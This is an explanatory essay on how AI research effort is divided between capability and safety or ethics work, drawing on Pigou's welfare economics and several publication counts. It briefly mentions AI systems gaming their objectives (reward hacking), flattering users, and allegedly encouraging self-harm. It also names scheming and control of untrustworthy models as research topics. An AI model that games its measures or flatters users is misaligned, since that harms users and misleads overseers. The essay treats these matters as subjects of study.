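# How AI research effort is divided between capability and responsibility work, and whether the division is socially optimal

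## What is being divided, and what "socially optimal" means

Research on artificial intelligence (AI) falls roughly into two kinds. Capability work makes AI systems able to do more, or to do the same things better or more cheaply. Responsibility work aims to make them safe, fair and answerable to the people they affect. Both draw on the same researchers, budgets and specialised chips, so effort that goes to one is unavailable to the other. Whether the present division serves society, and how to tell, are questions for economics as much as for computer science.

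Someone with a new doctorate in machine learning can join a team that trains a stronger language model or a team that studies how such a model misleads its users. A foundation can fund either team. A company can use a block of chips to run either team's experiments or to serve paying customers. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) presents an economic model of the company's choice. It starts from a company that puts 50 percent of its compute (computing power) into making models stronger, 5 percent into making them safer and 45 percent into serving customers.

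Nobody decides the overall division. Researchers choose their jobs, foundations and governments choose which grants to fund, and company executives allocate the chips. Outsiders know least about how executives allocate them. Frontier developers are companies that train the most capable AI models of their time. One of them, Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, runs its compute as one shared resource. According to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*, it does not disclose how it decides the split between training, research and customers.

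### Capability, safety, fairness and responsibility

Capability research is work meant to make AI systems perform more tasks, or perform them better or more cheaply. A current example is the work of Anthropic's Science of Scaling team. In Air Street Press' *Turning compute into intelligence*, the team's head, Ted Moskovitz, describes the job as working out "how to turn compute into smarter models".

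Safety research is work meant to stop AI systems causing unintended or catastrophic harm. The usual early example is *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*. In *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, Roytburg and Miller (2025) credit it with turning philosophers' worries into a technical agenda. One of its five problems is reward hacking, where a system scores well on the measure its designers set without doing what they wanted. The field has since broadened, and in *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research*, Hendrycks and Mazeika (2022) sort it into robustness (withstanding attacks and unusual situations), monitoring (spotting hazards), alignment (making the model itself less hazardous, for instance less dishonest) and systemic safety (reducing dangers in the model's surroundings, such as malicious use).

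Fairness research studies whether AI systems treat or harm groups of people unequally. For example, the 2018 test set Winogender uses sentences that differ only in the gender of a pronoun to test whether a model links certain occupations with men or women.

Responsibility work covers all research on safety, fairness, ethics, privacy and accountability, so it includes projects that are neither safety nor fairness research in the narrow sense. For example, Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* is accountability work. It proposes that developers publish how they allocate compute, how much of their research AI systems now do, and how well people oversee those systems.

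Responsibility work includes separate safety and ethics communities. According to Roytburg and Miller, safety researchers tend to trace a failure to a badly specified objective, while ethics researchers tend to trace it to old inequities that a system reproduces at scale. They classed only 9.5 percent of 6,442 safety or ethics papers from twelve conferences as mixed. Because a single keyword from the other side's list was enough to class a paper as mixed, the real overlap may be even smaller.

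The border between capability and responsibility is harder to draw. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) started from GPT-3, which OpenAI had trained to predict the next word of a text. They hired contractors to write good answers to users' requests and to rank the model's own answers, trained a second model to predict the rankings, and then tuned GPT-3 to score well with that second model. Contractors preferred the answers of the tuned model, InstructGPT, even in a version with less than a hundredth of GPT-3's parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). On tasks where the answer should contain only information from the prompt, InstructGPT made things up in 21 percent of cases, against 41 percent for GPT-3. It also produced about a quarter fewer toxic outputs than GPT-3 when the prompt asked for respect, but did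 not significantly improve on Winogender, a test of gender bias.

InstructGPT gave customers a better product and made the model more truthful, with no clear gain in fairness. Whether it counts as capability or safety work depends on the rule. Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, would classify anything that improves capability as capability compute, even if it also improves safety, so all of InstructGPT would count as capability. A rule based on the researchers' purpose would put much of it under safety. Dean and Larsen admit that a crisp definition is hard to give.

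### Papers, people, money and compute

Papers, people, money and compute are all ways to measure the division of effort, and they can disagree even when each is accurate. Suppose one in five researchers at a company works on safety, all researchers earn the same, safety experiments use 5 percent of the research chips, and the chips cost four times as much as the salaries. Safety then has 20 percent of the people, 5 percent of the compute and 8 percent of the money. Its share of the company's papers could be almost anything, even close to 100 percent if the company keeps capability results secret and lets its safety staff publish.

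Real figures have the same problem. Anthropic estimated that about 6 percent of its AI research compute went to safety in one week of July 2026. According to Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work*, the company said that the estimate was conservative and that some safety research depends more on human expertise than on chips. Paper counts are misleading in another way. Semafor's *Despite the AI safety hype, a new study finds little research* (2024) put safety's share of AI papers at 2 percent but noted that much safety work never becomes a public paper. The underlying study, by Georgetown University's Emerging Technology Observatory, did not show OpenAI as a major contributor to AI research, although OpenAI clearly did a substantial amount.

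The percentage spent on safety also depends on the denominator. In Gan's starting allocation, safety gets 5 percent of all compute, or about 9 percent of research compute, which excludes the chips that serve customers.

Public targets use different units, as two examples cited by Gan show. OpenAI pledged in 2023 to use 20 percent of the compute it had secured by then, over four years, to align superintelligent systems. Bengio and colleagues called in 2024 for at least a third of AI research and development budgets to go to safety and ethical use. OpenAI's target is a share of compute for one branch of safety research, while the other is a share of budgets and includes ethics, so a company could meet either target without meeting the other.

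### Who gains and who pays

Four economic terms recur in arguments about the division.

An externality is a benefit or harm that falls on people who are not party to a decision. For example, when a household burns leaves in its garden, the smoke drifts to the neighbours. *The Security Cost of Intelligence* (2026) models a firm whose use of AI exposes both itself and outsiders to losses from cyberattacks. The firm considers only its own losses. A planner who also counted the outsiders' losses would never deploy more AI than the firm, and under some conditions would deploy none where the firm deploys some.

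A public good is something that everyone can use at once and that nobody can easily be prevented from using. A published safety method is an example, since one developer's use of it leaves just as much for the next. *Cognitive Debt* (2026) treats society's ability to check what AI systems produce as a public good. Everyone benefits from living among people who can catch errors, but a person who delegates their thinking to AI considers only the loss to their own skill.

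Appropriability is the share of an innovation's value that the innovator can keep. A café that invents a popular cake keeps little of the value once the bakery across the street copies it, whereas a patent lets a drug company keep much more. A frontier developer can charge for access to a stronger model but can't charge rivals for a safety technique it has already published, though it may gain some reputation.

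The marginal social return is the benefit to everyone from one more unit of effort, minus any harm it causes. For example, one more night bus gets its passengers home and reduces the number of drunk drivers on the road, but it also costs people along the route some sleep. All of these effects count, regardless of who pays the fare. "Marginal" means that we count only the effects of the extra bus, which depend on how many buses already run. A twentieth bus may run empty even if the second was full.

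### The condition for an optimum

The standard test comes from the economist Arthur Pigou's *The Economics of Welfare* (1920). He reasoned that when resources yield less for society in one use than in another, moving some of them to the better use raises the total yield. The total can therefore be highest only when the last unit of effort yields the same social return in either use.

Suppose, with invented figures, that the last year of researcher time spent on safety brings society $3 million of benefit and the last year spent on capability brings $1 million. Moving one year from capability to safety would then add $3 million of benefit and lose $1 million. Each later move adds less and loses more, because safety researchers take up their most promising problems first and capability teams have to give up increasingly valuable work. Once the two figures are equal, say at $2 million, moving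 more time no longer increases the total benefit.

The socially optimal division need not be equal. A smoke alarm that costs a tiny fraction of the price of a house may save a family's life, and a second one upstairs is worth buying, but a thirtieth is a waste of money. A division of 95 to 5 is optimal if the last unit of effort on each side produces the same benefit. The 2 percent of papers in the Georgetown study is therefore not enough by itself to show that society neglects safety. Showing that would also require an estimate of the value of the next safety paper and of the work it would have displaced.

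Pigou added a qualification that matters for research, which is that moving resources has a cost. If retraining a capability specialist for safety work costs $50,000 for each year she then works, society gains from the move only if her work is worth over $50,000 a year more to society in safety than in capability. A division can therefore be the best available given where people already work, even if nobody would choose it from scratch.

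The other qualification is that equal returns show only that a division is better than those close to it. Pigou compared such divisions to hilltops, since there may be a higher one elsewhere. This happens when returns rise with scale over some range. Several hundred safety researchers might each achieve a lot, for example, even if a dozen without shared tools or trained students would each achieve little. Adding one researcher would then seem not to be worthwhile, although a large expansion would be. Whether safety research behaves like this is an empirical question, but a test that moves one unit of effort at a time would not detect it.

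### Optimal by what measure, and compared with what

Pigou's total was a sum of money values, which gives more weight to the wants of richer people. Pigou held that moving income from a rich person to a poor one of similar temperament raises total satisfaction, because it meets more intense wants, provided that total output does not shrink. The choice of measure can therefore change how research projects rank. For example, a fairness project that stops a lending system from wrongly refusing poor applicants may score modestly in dollars and highly in satisfaction. Other choices are at least as contentious, such as how much weight to give people not yet born, or patients who die waiting for a treatment that faster AI progress would have delivered. Because of these choices, two people could agree on every fact about AI research and still disagree about the optimal split.

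Whether a division is "optimal" also depends on the alternatives considered. The ideal, which economists call the first best, is the division that would be chosen by a planner who knew every return, counted everyone affected and could move effort at will. No such planner exists. Pigou observed that self-interest, left alone, tends to equalize private returns across uses, but equalizes social returns only where the two coincide. Governments can fund, tax or regulate, but they have poor information, and an auditor trying to enforce a safety share would have difficulty classifying work like InstructGPT.

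Gan's model has a limited planner of this realistic kind. A regulator minimises the probability of catastrophe, subject to a cap on the services customers lose and a maximum delay of 12 months for any new capability. The delay limit stands in for a rival who might overtake. The resulting division is the best one under those limits, and a different cap would give a different division. Almost any division falls short of the first best, so it is much easier to show that the present one does than to show that a feasible policy would improve on it.

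### Three positions on the present division

Some hold that society does too little responsibility work, so that an additional unit of it would benefit society more than an additional unit of capability research. Bengio and colleagues take this position in calling for a third of budgets to go to responsibility work. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, took a related view in September 2026, when he urged the industry to slow down so that safety measures could catch up, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). The same article reports an outside evaluator's finding that Anthropic was developing its systems about twice as fast as a year earlier. Those who want more responsibility work disagree about which kind is needed. Some ethics researchers make what Roytburg and Miller call the distraction argument, that attention to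 speculative extinction risks draws talent and money away from harms that marginalised groups already suffer. On that view, a larger total for responsibility work could still serve society badly if safety research absorbed all of it.

Others think the division is about right. Companies can say that they build safety into ordinary product work, where it doesn't show up in counts of papers and teams, and customers do pay for models that follow instructions and invent fewer facts. Semafor adds the argument that researchers have to build advanced systems to learn how to guard against them, which would make some capability research an input to safety. Ghaffary, in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development*, reports that Sam Altman of OpenAI and Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia answered Amodei by arguing that AI companies would pace themselves safely. Their argument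 was about speed, but it rests on the same premise that developers' own incentives are good enough.

The remaining camp says that society is already too cautious, which delays the benefits of AI. Semafor associates this view with effective accelerationism, a movement whose members believe that dwelling on the risks of technology does more harm than good. They argue, among other things, that 30,000 safety papers in five years is plenty for so young a technology. This argument is weak because the number of papers doesn't measure the value of the next one. The case is stronger when it is based on the harm from delay. Someone who thinks catastrophe is very unlikely, and who expects faster progress to bring cures and cheaper services to millions of people, can validly conclude from Pigou's condition that society is too cautious.

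All three camps assume that safety research works at least to some degree. Tamlyn Hunt, whose *Scientific American* article Semafor quotes as a dissenting view, denies this for systems far more intelligent than people and wants development to pause. If he is right, additional safety research would achieve almost nothing and additional capability research would do net harm, so society would do best to put less effort into AI overall, however it divided the rest.

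## How much published AI research is about safety and responsibility

Papers are the easiest part of AI research to count because their titles and abstracts are public. In recent counts, safety papers make up between 2 and 8 percent of the total. The estimates vary this much mainly because they are based on different collections of papers, different years and different definitions of "safety".

### About 2 percent of all AI articles

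The 2 percent figure that Semafor reported comes from the broadest count, by Georgetown University's Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO), which uses a database of hundreds of millions of scholarly articles. ETO's *The state of global AI safety research* estimated that about 30,000 articles published between 2017 and 2022 were about AI safety. An update, *Still a drop in the bucket*, puts the number at about 45,000 for 2018 to 2023, again about 2 percent of AI research.

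To find these articles, ETO wrote a very broad definition of AI safety and trained a machine-learning model to apply it. Prominent clusters in its first count included algorithmic fairness, gender bias, explainable machine learning and data poisoning (sabotaging a model through its training data). ETO warns that the model sometimes picks out articles that don't belong. The count also leaves out unpublished research and articles published only in Chinese.

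The 2 percent figure is a six-year average, and safety's share may have risen during that period. ETO found that safety research grew by 312 percent between 2018 and 2023, roughly quadrupling. Its share therefore rose if AI research as a whole grew more slowly. The *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), an annual survey of the field by Stanford University's Institute for Human-Centered AI (HAI), implies that AI publications in computer science grew about 2.4-fold in the ten years to 2023. If ETO's wider collection grew at a similar pace, safety's share was below 2 percent in 2018 and above it by 2023.

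### A steep rise at the leading conferences

Machine-learning researchers publish much of their most influential work at conferences. A classification from 2026 covers all 55,794 papers that three of the best known, ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS, accepted from 2019 onwards, except for NeurIPS 2026, which had yet to take place. A language model read each title and abstract and chose one of four classes:

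- safety, meaning work on frontier systems and on misalignment, where a system pursues something its developers did not intend
- truthfulness, reliability and explainability
- ethics and fairness
- general capabilities

It placed 2,328 papers in the safety class, or 4.2 percent. From 2019 to 2026, the yearly share rose from 0.3 percent to 8.3 percent, and the number of safety papers rose from 9 to 999.

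Most of the new safety papers came from outside the organisations known for safety work, which suggests that ordinary machine-learning researchers now choose to work on the topic. A search of the full texts checked for authors or funding from a list of safety organisations, training programmes and funders, as well as frontier developers such as OpenAI. It found such links in 5 of the 9 safety papers from 2019 and 150 of the 954 available for 2026, so about 85 percent of the increase came from elsewhere. The list is incomplete and the search probably missed around a tenth of the affiliations, but it would have to have missed far more to change this conclusion.

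*Whose Safety?* (Silva and Oduro, 2026) covers a wider set of venues, with 69,290 papers from ten conferences between 2020 and 2025. The ten are the same three conferences, the general AI conference AAAI, three conferences on language processing, and three on ethics and society, including FAccT (fairness, accountability and transparency) and AIES (AI, ethics and society). Silva and Oduro defined safety research as work on aligning, interpreting or securing highly capable systems against misalignment, misuse, loss of control and catastrophe. They defined ethics research as work on harms that AI systems cause to people and groups, such as discrimination and loss of privacy.

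On these definitions, safety papers rose from 34 (0.5 percent of the total) in 2020 to 1,282 (6.4 percent) in 2025. Their share rose most sharply between 2023 and 2024, from 1.5 to 4.0 percent. Ethics papers rose from 318 to 1,213 but stayed at roughly 5 to 7 percent of the total, and safety papers overtook them in 2025.

According to the distraction argument, safety research draws talent and money away from work on present harms. The number of ethics papers nearly quadrupled while safety research boomed, so ethics research did not shrink in absolute terms, though safety may have slowed its growth. At the general and language conferences, where most researchers publish, ethics had fallen to 4.2 percent of papers by 2025. Publication counts can't show how many of the new safety authors would otherwise have worked on ethics and how many on capability.

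Stanford HAI also counts papers on "responsible AI" by searching for keywords at six conferences (ICLR, ICML, NeurIPS, AAAI, FAccT and AIES). It found 329 papers in 2019, 1,278 in 2024 and 1,521 in 2025. Of the 2025 papers, 641 concerned security and safety, 462 fairness and bias, 405 transparency and explainability, and 248 privacy and data governance, with some papers counted in more than one category. From 2024 to 2025, security and safety added the most papers, while privacy and data governance grew by the largest percentage.

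But the conferences grew too. Responsible AI papers made up about 8 percent of papers at each of the four general conferences in 2025, a share that Stanford HAI describes as flat since 2019. This is hard to reconcile with Silva and Oduro's data, in which the combined share for safety and ethics rose from 5.1 percent in 2020 to 12.4 percent in 2025.

The keywords are the more likely explanation. They identify only 67 percent of the papers at FAccT and 55 percent at AIES, although both conferences are dedicated to this kind of research. They probably miss relevant papers elsewhere too, and may miss more as researchers adopt new terms. I trust the rising trend more, although the two studies that found it are not fully independent, because both used DeepSeek's language models and nearly the same four classes.

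### Why 2 percent and 8.3 percent can both be right

| Count | Collection | What it counts | Method | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ETO | AI articles with English titles and abstracts, 2018–2023 | Safety, very broadly | Trained classifier | About 2% |
| Three-conference classification | ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS, 2019–2026 | Safety of frontier systems | Language model | 4.2% overall, 8.3% in 2026 |
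| Silva and Oduro | Ten conferences, 2020–2025 | Safety and ethics, separately | Language model, two passes | 6.4% and 6.0% in 2025 |
| Stanford HAI | Four general conferences, 2025 | Responsible AI | Keywords | About 8% |
| Roytburg and Miller | Twelve conferences, 2020–2025 | Safety or ethics | Keywords, then language model | 6.3% |

Much of the gap comes from the difference in years. The 8.3 percent describes 2026, while ETO's data stop in 2023, just before the steepest growth. From 2020 to 2023, years that both counts cover, the ten conferences that Silva and Oduro counted accepted 34,617 papers. Only 320 of them, or 0.9 percent, were safety papers, a lower share than ETO's 2 percent.

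The numerators also differ, because ETO's safety articles include work on fairness and gender bias, which Silva and Oduro classify as ethics. Adding their ethics papers to their safety papers brings the conference share for those years to between 6 and 8 percent, three or four times ETO's share. This combined category only roughly matches ETO's definition, but it makes the comparison fairer.

The remaining difference comes from the denominator, which depends on the venues counted. If 45,000 articles are 2 percent of the total, ETO's collection holds more than two million AI articles. ICLR and ICML together accepted about 12,000 papers in 2026, and most AI research appears in neither. Stanford HAI counted about 258,000 AI publications in computer science in 2024, including about 124,000 in journals and 62,000 at conferences of every kind. A journal article about training a network to find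 cracks in bridges counts as AI research, but there is little reason to discuss misaligned language models in it.

There is no agreed count of all AI research. Stanford HAI's count for 2018 to 2023 would be less than 1.5 million publications even if every year had matched 2023's output. ETO's 45,000 articles would be at least 3 percent of that smaller total, although some of them would fall outside computer science.

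The conference figures are a better guide to what researchers who develop new machine-learning methods choose to work on, while the 2 percent figure is more informative about AI research in general, including the applied work that universities and governments fund.

### How the definition changes the share

In an invented collection of 1,000 papers, 25 are about aligning or testing advanced models, 15 about interpretability (working out what happens inside a model), 30 about robustness, 20 about privacy and 30 about fairness. The other 880 are about making systems more capable.

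| Papers that count | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Alignment and testing | 25 | 2.5% |
| The same, plus interpretability | 40 | 4.0% |
| The same, plus robustness | 70 | 7.0% |
| The same, plus privacy | 90 | 9.0% |
| The same, plus fairness | 120 | 12.0% |

The share of papers about safety and responsibility goes from 2.5 to 12 percent without any change in the papers. Adding 5,000 papers that apply AI to crops, X-rays and traffic, without addressing safety or responsibility, would then lower the share from 12 to 2 percent.

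Real counts are just as sensitive to how safety is defined. Interpretability accounts for 657 of the 2,328 safety papers in the three-conference classification. Excluding those papers as basic science would lower safety's share over the whole period from 4.2 to 3.0 percent.

Silva and Oduro measured the effect of definitions by comparing their classifications of 4,317 papers with those of Roytburg and Miller, who had searched for 114 safety and 102 ethics keywords and then had a language model check the results. The two studies largely agreed about ethics. Silva and Oduro put 81 percent of Roytburg and Miller's ethics papers in their own ethics class. However, they classified only 27 percent of the 1,882 papers that Roytburg and Miller called safety as safety, with 31 percent going to reliability and 32 percent to general machine learning. Silva and Oduro attribute the difference to the older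 study's broader definition of safety, which includes robustness, and to papers that use safety vocabulary in another sense.

Some of Silva and Oduro's classification rules affect the trend as well as the level. They count an attack on a narrow vision model as reliability research but an attack on a language model as safety research, so similar work could have moved into the safety class as researchers switched from image classifiers to chatbots. But this shift can't explain most of the growth. Red-teaming (attacking a model to find its failures) and adversarial robustness together supplied 549 safety papers over the six years. Even if all of them had appeared in 2025, removing them would leave 733 safety papers that year, a 3.6 percent share, which is about seven times the share in 2020.

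Classifiers also make mistakes under any definition. Silva and Oduro's first pass deliberately kept doubtful papers and found 3,172 on safety. A closer reading kept the 2,182 papers judged to treat safety as at least as important as their other goals. When a language model from a different family repeated this check on a sample, it agreed in 85 percent of cases. But two models would often agree by chance, because most papers pass the check and both models usually answer yes. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for this, was 0.46, where 0 means no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement.

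One of the study's authors examined the 34 disagreements about this check and sided with the original model in 29. The review did not cover papers that both models got wrong. The exact level is therefore uncertain, and the looser first pass would put safety at about 8 percent in 2025 instead of 6.4. The upward trend is more certain because it appears in both versions.

### What safety and ethics papers study

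Safety research is concentrated in a few topics. In Silva and Oduro's data, interpretability makes up 35 percent of safety papers, red-teaming 19 percent and alignment training (training a model to behave as its developers intend) 18 percent. The same three topics are among the four largest subfields in the three-conference classification, with 657 papers on interpretability, 457 on alignment training, 298 on adversarial robustness and 286 on red-teaming. The next largest are safeguards (199) and scalable oversight (164), the study of ways to supervise systems whose work people can't easily check.

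Few papers explicitly aim to prevent catastrophe. Silva and Oduro found only 28, or 1.3 percent of safety research, whose main topic was biological risk, dangerous-capability tests, scheming by models, or control (limiting the damage an untrustworthy model could do). The three-conference classification puts 101 papers, or 4.3 percent, in the same four topics. Silva and Oduro conclude that the risks the field cites publicly to justify its work are almost absent from its peer-reviewed research. This is slightly stronger than the numbers support, because each paper has only one main topic, and a method for detecting deception inside a model may count as interpretability. Both counts also exclude preprints, workshops and company reports, where much of the work on control and scheming appears.

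The mix of safety research has also changed. Interpretability and related work fell from 56 percent of safety papers in 2020 to 33 percent in 2025, while work on attacking, defending, constraining and testing models rose from 18 to 60 percent. There were about 6 papers on agent foundations, the mathematical theory of goal-directed systems, in 2020 and about 8 in 2025. Silva and Oduro say that this work almost disappeared, but that is true only of its share, which fell from 18 percent to under 1 percent as other safety research grew. The 2020 percentages are unreliable because they are based on only 34 safety papers.

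The mix of topics in ethics research has been steadier. Over the six years, 42 percent of the ethics papers Silva and Oduro studied concerned fairness and discrimination, and 23 percent concerned privacy and surveillance. Another 17 percent dealt with information, society and values, a group that includes misinformation and copyright. Accountability, participation, governance and auditing each accounted for between 4 and 5 percent.

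Ethics papers cover different topics at different venues. At NeurIPS and ICML, almost half are about privacy, a topic suited to mathematical guarantees. FAccT and AIES publish far more on governance, participation and accountability, so a count restricted to machine-learning conferences misses much of the research on who is responsible for an AI system's decisions. Of the safety papers, 97 percent appeared at the general and language venues, and only 63 appeared at the three ethics venues in six years.

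Safety and ethics papers also rely on different evidence. About 94 percent of safety papers use automated metrics, compared with 69 percent of ethics papers. Only 1.1 percent of safety papers study people, compared with 10.5 percent of ethics papers, and 0.4 percent of safety papers include audits, compared with 4.9 percent of ethics papers. Abstracts mention harm to people or social groups in 11 percent of safety papers and 78 percent of ethics papers.

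Silva and Oduro are mainly concerned with racial harm, particularly anti-Black harm. Only 8 of the 2,182 safety papers mention race, and none names Black communities. Silva and Oduro acknowledge that this is partly because the definitions class most research on social bias in language models as ethics. The wording of the abstracts is stronger evidence because it doesn't depend on how the papers are classed. Of 254 papers that focus on race, only 3 describe the harm in terms of safety. Some of the others show that safety measures themselves cause harm, such as toxicity filters that work badly for speakers of African American English. The share of research classed as safety can therefore rise while racial harm remains almost unaddressed.

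### Safety work that never becomes a paper

The objection that companies build safety into ordinary product work is correct but limited. Their engineers filter chatbot answers, test models before release and watch for abuse by customers, so 2 percent of articles does not imply 2 percent of effort.

But capability work also goes unpublished. Companies produced over 90 percent of the notable AI models of 2025, according to Stanford HAI, and developers released 80 of that year's 95 notable models without their training code. Safety's share of published research therefore understates its share of effort only if a larger fraction of safety work than of capability work stays private. The opposite is also plausible, since a company has more to lose by publishing a training recipe than a test for dishonest answers.

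Secrecy could also distort the trend, because safety's share would rise if companies stopped publishing capability research, even if nobody did more safety work. But secrecy is not the main cause of the rise at the conferences, where total papers almost tripled between 2020 and 2025 while safety papers increased 38-fold.

Paper counts also measure the supply of safety knowledge as a public good, which a fix inside one company's product can't increase. Other researchers seem to use this knowledge. ETO found that the average safety article had 28 citations, compared with 16 for the average AI article, although citations also reflect how fashionable a topic is. What the papers contain matters for the same reason. Companies may be auditing their deployed systems thoroughly, but only 0.4 percent of safety papers contain an audit, so outsiders have little published evidence to check whether they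 are.

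## How companies and universities differ in what they study

Counts of the whole field combine papers from universities, where researchers largely choose their own topics, with papers from companies, which have products to sell. Two large studies have compared the groups, but they cover different companies and different parts of responsibility work, so their findings may not conflict even though they seem to. One found that companies neglect responsibility research, while the other found that the best-known AI companies devote a larger share of their papers to safety than leading universities do.

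### Most companies publish nothing on responsible AI

*The Narrow Depth and Breadth of Corporate Responsible AI Research* (Ahmed, Das and colleagues, 2024) defines responsible AI research as the critical examination of AI's ethical, social and legal dimensions. An audit of a hiring system for bias clearly fits this definition, but a method for making a chatbot follow instructions fits less well. The study used five datasets, with more than 6 million peer-reviewed articles and 32 million patent citations, to examine companies' publications, conference presence and paper topics, as well as the research that patents cite.

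Ahmed and colleagues found that only 34.5 percent of 519 companies that publish AI research had published any on responsible AI. The share may be low partly because many companies publish few papers of any kind. If 6 percent of AI papers dealt with responsibility and every company picked its topics at random, a company with five AI papers would have a 73 percent chance of having none on responsibility.

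The results for leading companies are more informative because these companies publish a lot. Like nearly everyone, they produced much less responsible AI research than conventional AI research. They also produced less responsible AI research than leading universities did, even though industry dominates conventional AI research.

Companies' responsible AI papers also covered a narrower range of topics, which may be partly because there were fewer of them.

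The patent data can indicate whether companies use responsible AI research done by others. Patents cite earlier work that an invention builds on or has to differ from, and industry patents rarely cite the responsible AI literature. This is some evidence that the research has little influence on commercial technology. However, a company can fix a biased product without patenting the fix, and much of the literature is about laws and institutions, so a patent would have no reason to cite it.

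Ahmed and colleagues conclude that AI development could diverge from a socially optimal path, but their counts can't establish this, because Pigou's condition depends on the value of the next paper, regardless of who writes it. Universities may be better placed to do critical research on AI products, since their researchers don't work for the companies they criticize. If so, the low corporate share would do little harm as long as companies acted on what universities found. For this reason, the patent results matter more than the publication gap, although they are harder to interpret.

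### Leading companies publish a larger share on safety

*Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss, Moure and colleagues, 2025) compares the research of five companies (Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) with that of six American universities (Carnegie Mellon, MIT, New York University, Stanford, Berkeley and the University of Washington). The researchers collected 9,439 papers from January 2020 to March 2025 on generative AI, meaning systems that produce text, images or other content. They used an OpenAI model to help identify 1,178 of these as safety and reliability research. Their definition includes technical and policy work on reducing harm and any work that makes models more reliable, so a paper on reducing factual errors would count, although it might not meet Ahmed and colleagues' definition.

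Many AI papers have authors from several institutions, so Strauss and colleagues divided the credit for each paper according to each institution's share of the authors. *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry*, by Deng, Balayn and colleagues (2026), is a useful example, although it is too recent to be in the data. Five of its nine authors are at Microsoft Research and three are at Carnegie Mellon, so Microsoft would get credit for five-ninths of the paper and Carnegie Mellon for a third.

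On this basis, 16 percent of company papers were about safety and reliability, compared with 12 percent of university papers. In the undivided counts, the shares were 15 percent for companies (383 of 2,540 papers) and 12 percent for universities (795 of 6,899). These totals rest on the assumption that the published figures for generative AI papers exclude the safety papers, because otherwise the totals would not add up to 9,439.

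The difference in citations is much larger. With credit divided, the universities published 3,578 papers on generative AI, which had 78,858 citations, an average of 22 per paper. The companies published 1,527 papers, which had 119,845 citations, an average of 78 per paper. OpenAI's papers averaged 278 citations and Anthropic's 131. In safety and reliability research, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each had far more citations than any of the six universities.

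Choice of topic doesn't explain this gap. After allowing for a paper's subject, Strauss and colleagues found that a company paper had about a 9 percent chance of being among the most-cited 1 percent, compared with no more than about 2 percent for a university paper. The true gap is probably larger, because their data include only an early version of the InstructGPT paper with no recorded citations, while the final version had about 13,000.

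Citations measure attention, and a company with a famous chatbot may get attention for work that few would notice if it came from a university. Citations also don't show where an idea began. Strauss and colleagues point out that universities often establish the concepts that companies later apply and refine.

### Harms that appear after release

The companies' safety research is mostly about alignment, testing and evaluation, which largely take place before a model reaches the public. Ethics and bias are far more prominent in the universities' research. Strauss and colleagues say that only academic researchers now pay attention to these topics, but their charts omit categories with fewer than ten papers, so some company work could be missing.

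They also searched titles and abstracts for terms linked to eight areas where deployed AI systems could do serious harm. These included medicine, finance, misinformation, copyright and effects on users' behaviour, such as persuasion. Only 67 company papers (4 percent) and 217 university papers (6 percent) matched.

The universities published a little over twice as many generative AI papers as the companies, but more than six times as many on misinformation (53 against 8). Accuracy, which includes invented facts and coding errors, is the exception. The companies published 24 papers on it and the universities 28, so it made up about twice as large a share of the companies' research as of the universities'. Without the accuracy papers, the overall shares would be about 3 percent for companies and 5 percent for universities.

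A likely reason is that customers notice when a chatbot invents a court case, and they may stop paying for it. A chatbot that flatters its users or keeps them talking late into the night can be profitable even when it is bad for them. The companies published 6 papers on behavioural effects and the universities published 16, but none of these papers covered addiction or the relationships people form with chatbots. The chatbot company Character.ai was already facing lawsuits alleging that its bots had encouraged teenagers to harm themselves.

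These figures are approximate because they come from keyword searches. The medical search looked for terms such as "hospital" and "clinician", so it would miss a paper that mentioned only patients and diagnoses. On the other hand, only 26 percent of the medical papers and 18 percent of the finance papers were about safety.

Strauss and colleagues say that companies "severely neglect" risks after release, but universities did only slightly better, with 6 percent against 4. Strauss and colleagues also had language models examine the testing papers and found that only about 15 to 35 percent dealt substantively with systems in use. The balance between work before and after release was about the same at companies and universities. Only four papers in the collection covered moderation and filtering, although companies rely on both every day. The neglect of harms in use is therefore better described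 as a problem across the whole field that is somewhat worse at companies.

### Which safety topics companies choose

*Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* (Delaney, Guest and Williams, 2024) looked more closely at Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. It found 80 of their papers from January 2022 to July 2024 about developing systems that are unlikely to cause large-scale accidents or enable large-scale misuse. It then considered how each kind of research would benefit a company by improving its reputation, making it easier to comply with regulation and making its products more useful.

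| Kind of research | Papers | Main incentive or obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| Better use of human feedback in training | 31 | Makes chatbots more helpful |
| Interpretability | 19 | Helps with hiring and may lead to better models |
| Robustness | 10 | Allows use in higher-stakes settings |
| Safety evaluations | 9 | Help convince regulators and customers |
| Power-seeking tendencies | 3 | Restraints could make AI agents less useful |
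| Honesty | 3 | Makes models more dependable |
| Safety by design (alternatives to current training methods) | 2 | Unlikely to improve products soon |
| Unlearning (removing dangerous knowledge) | 2 | Helps with privacy law and reduces misuse |
| Model organisms (models built to misbehave, for study) | 1 | Could invite regulation or legal liability |

The search found no company papers on interactions between several AI systems or on the control of untrustworthy models, but this doesn't show that the companies did no such work. The search required certain words in the title and a company researcher as first author, so it missed Melting Pot, a set of tests for cooperation between AI systems that Google DeepMind had helped develop.

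Delaney and colleagues expected three areas to remain neglected without outside support: model organisms, interactions between AI systems, and safety by design. They saw little reason for companies to become more interested in any of them. For example, a company that builds a deceptive model to study it also creates evidence that it knew its products might deceive, which could make the company easier to sue for negligence.

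Incentives fit the top and bottom of the table quite well but don't explain the 19 papers on interpretability. Few customers can see progress on it, and its benefits for products are indirect. Anthropic wrote 12 of these papers, and Delaney and colleagues suggest this may reflect the company's history and values, though they left values out of the rest of their analysis. We can also easily think of an incentive for a topic after finding that companies work on it, so the match between incentives and papers is only suggestive.

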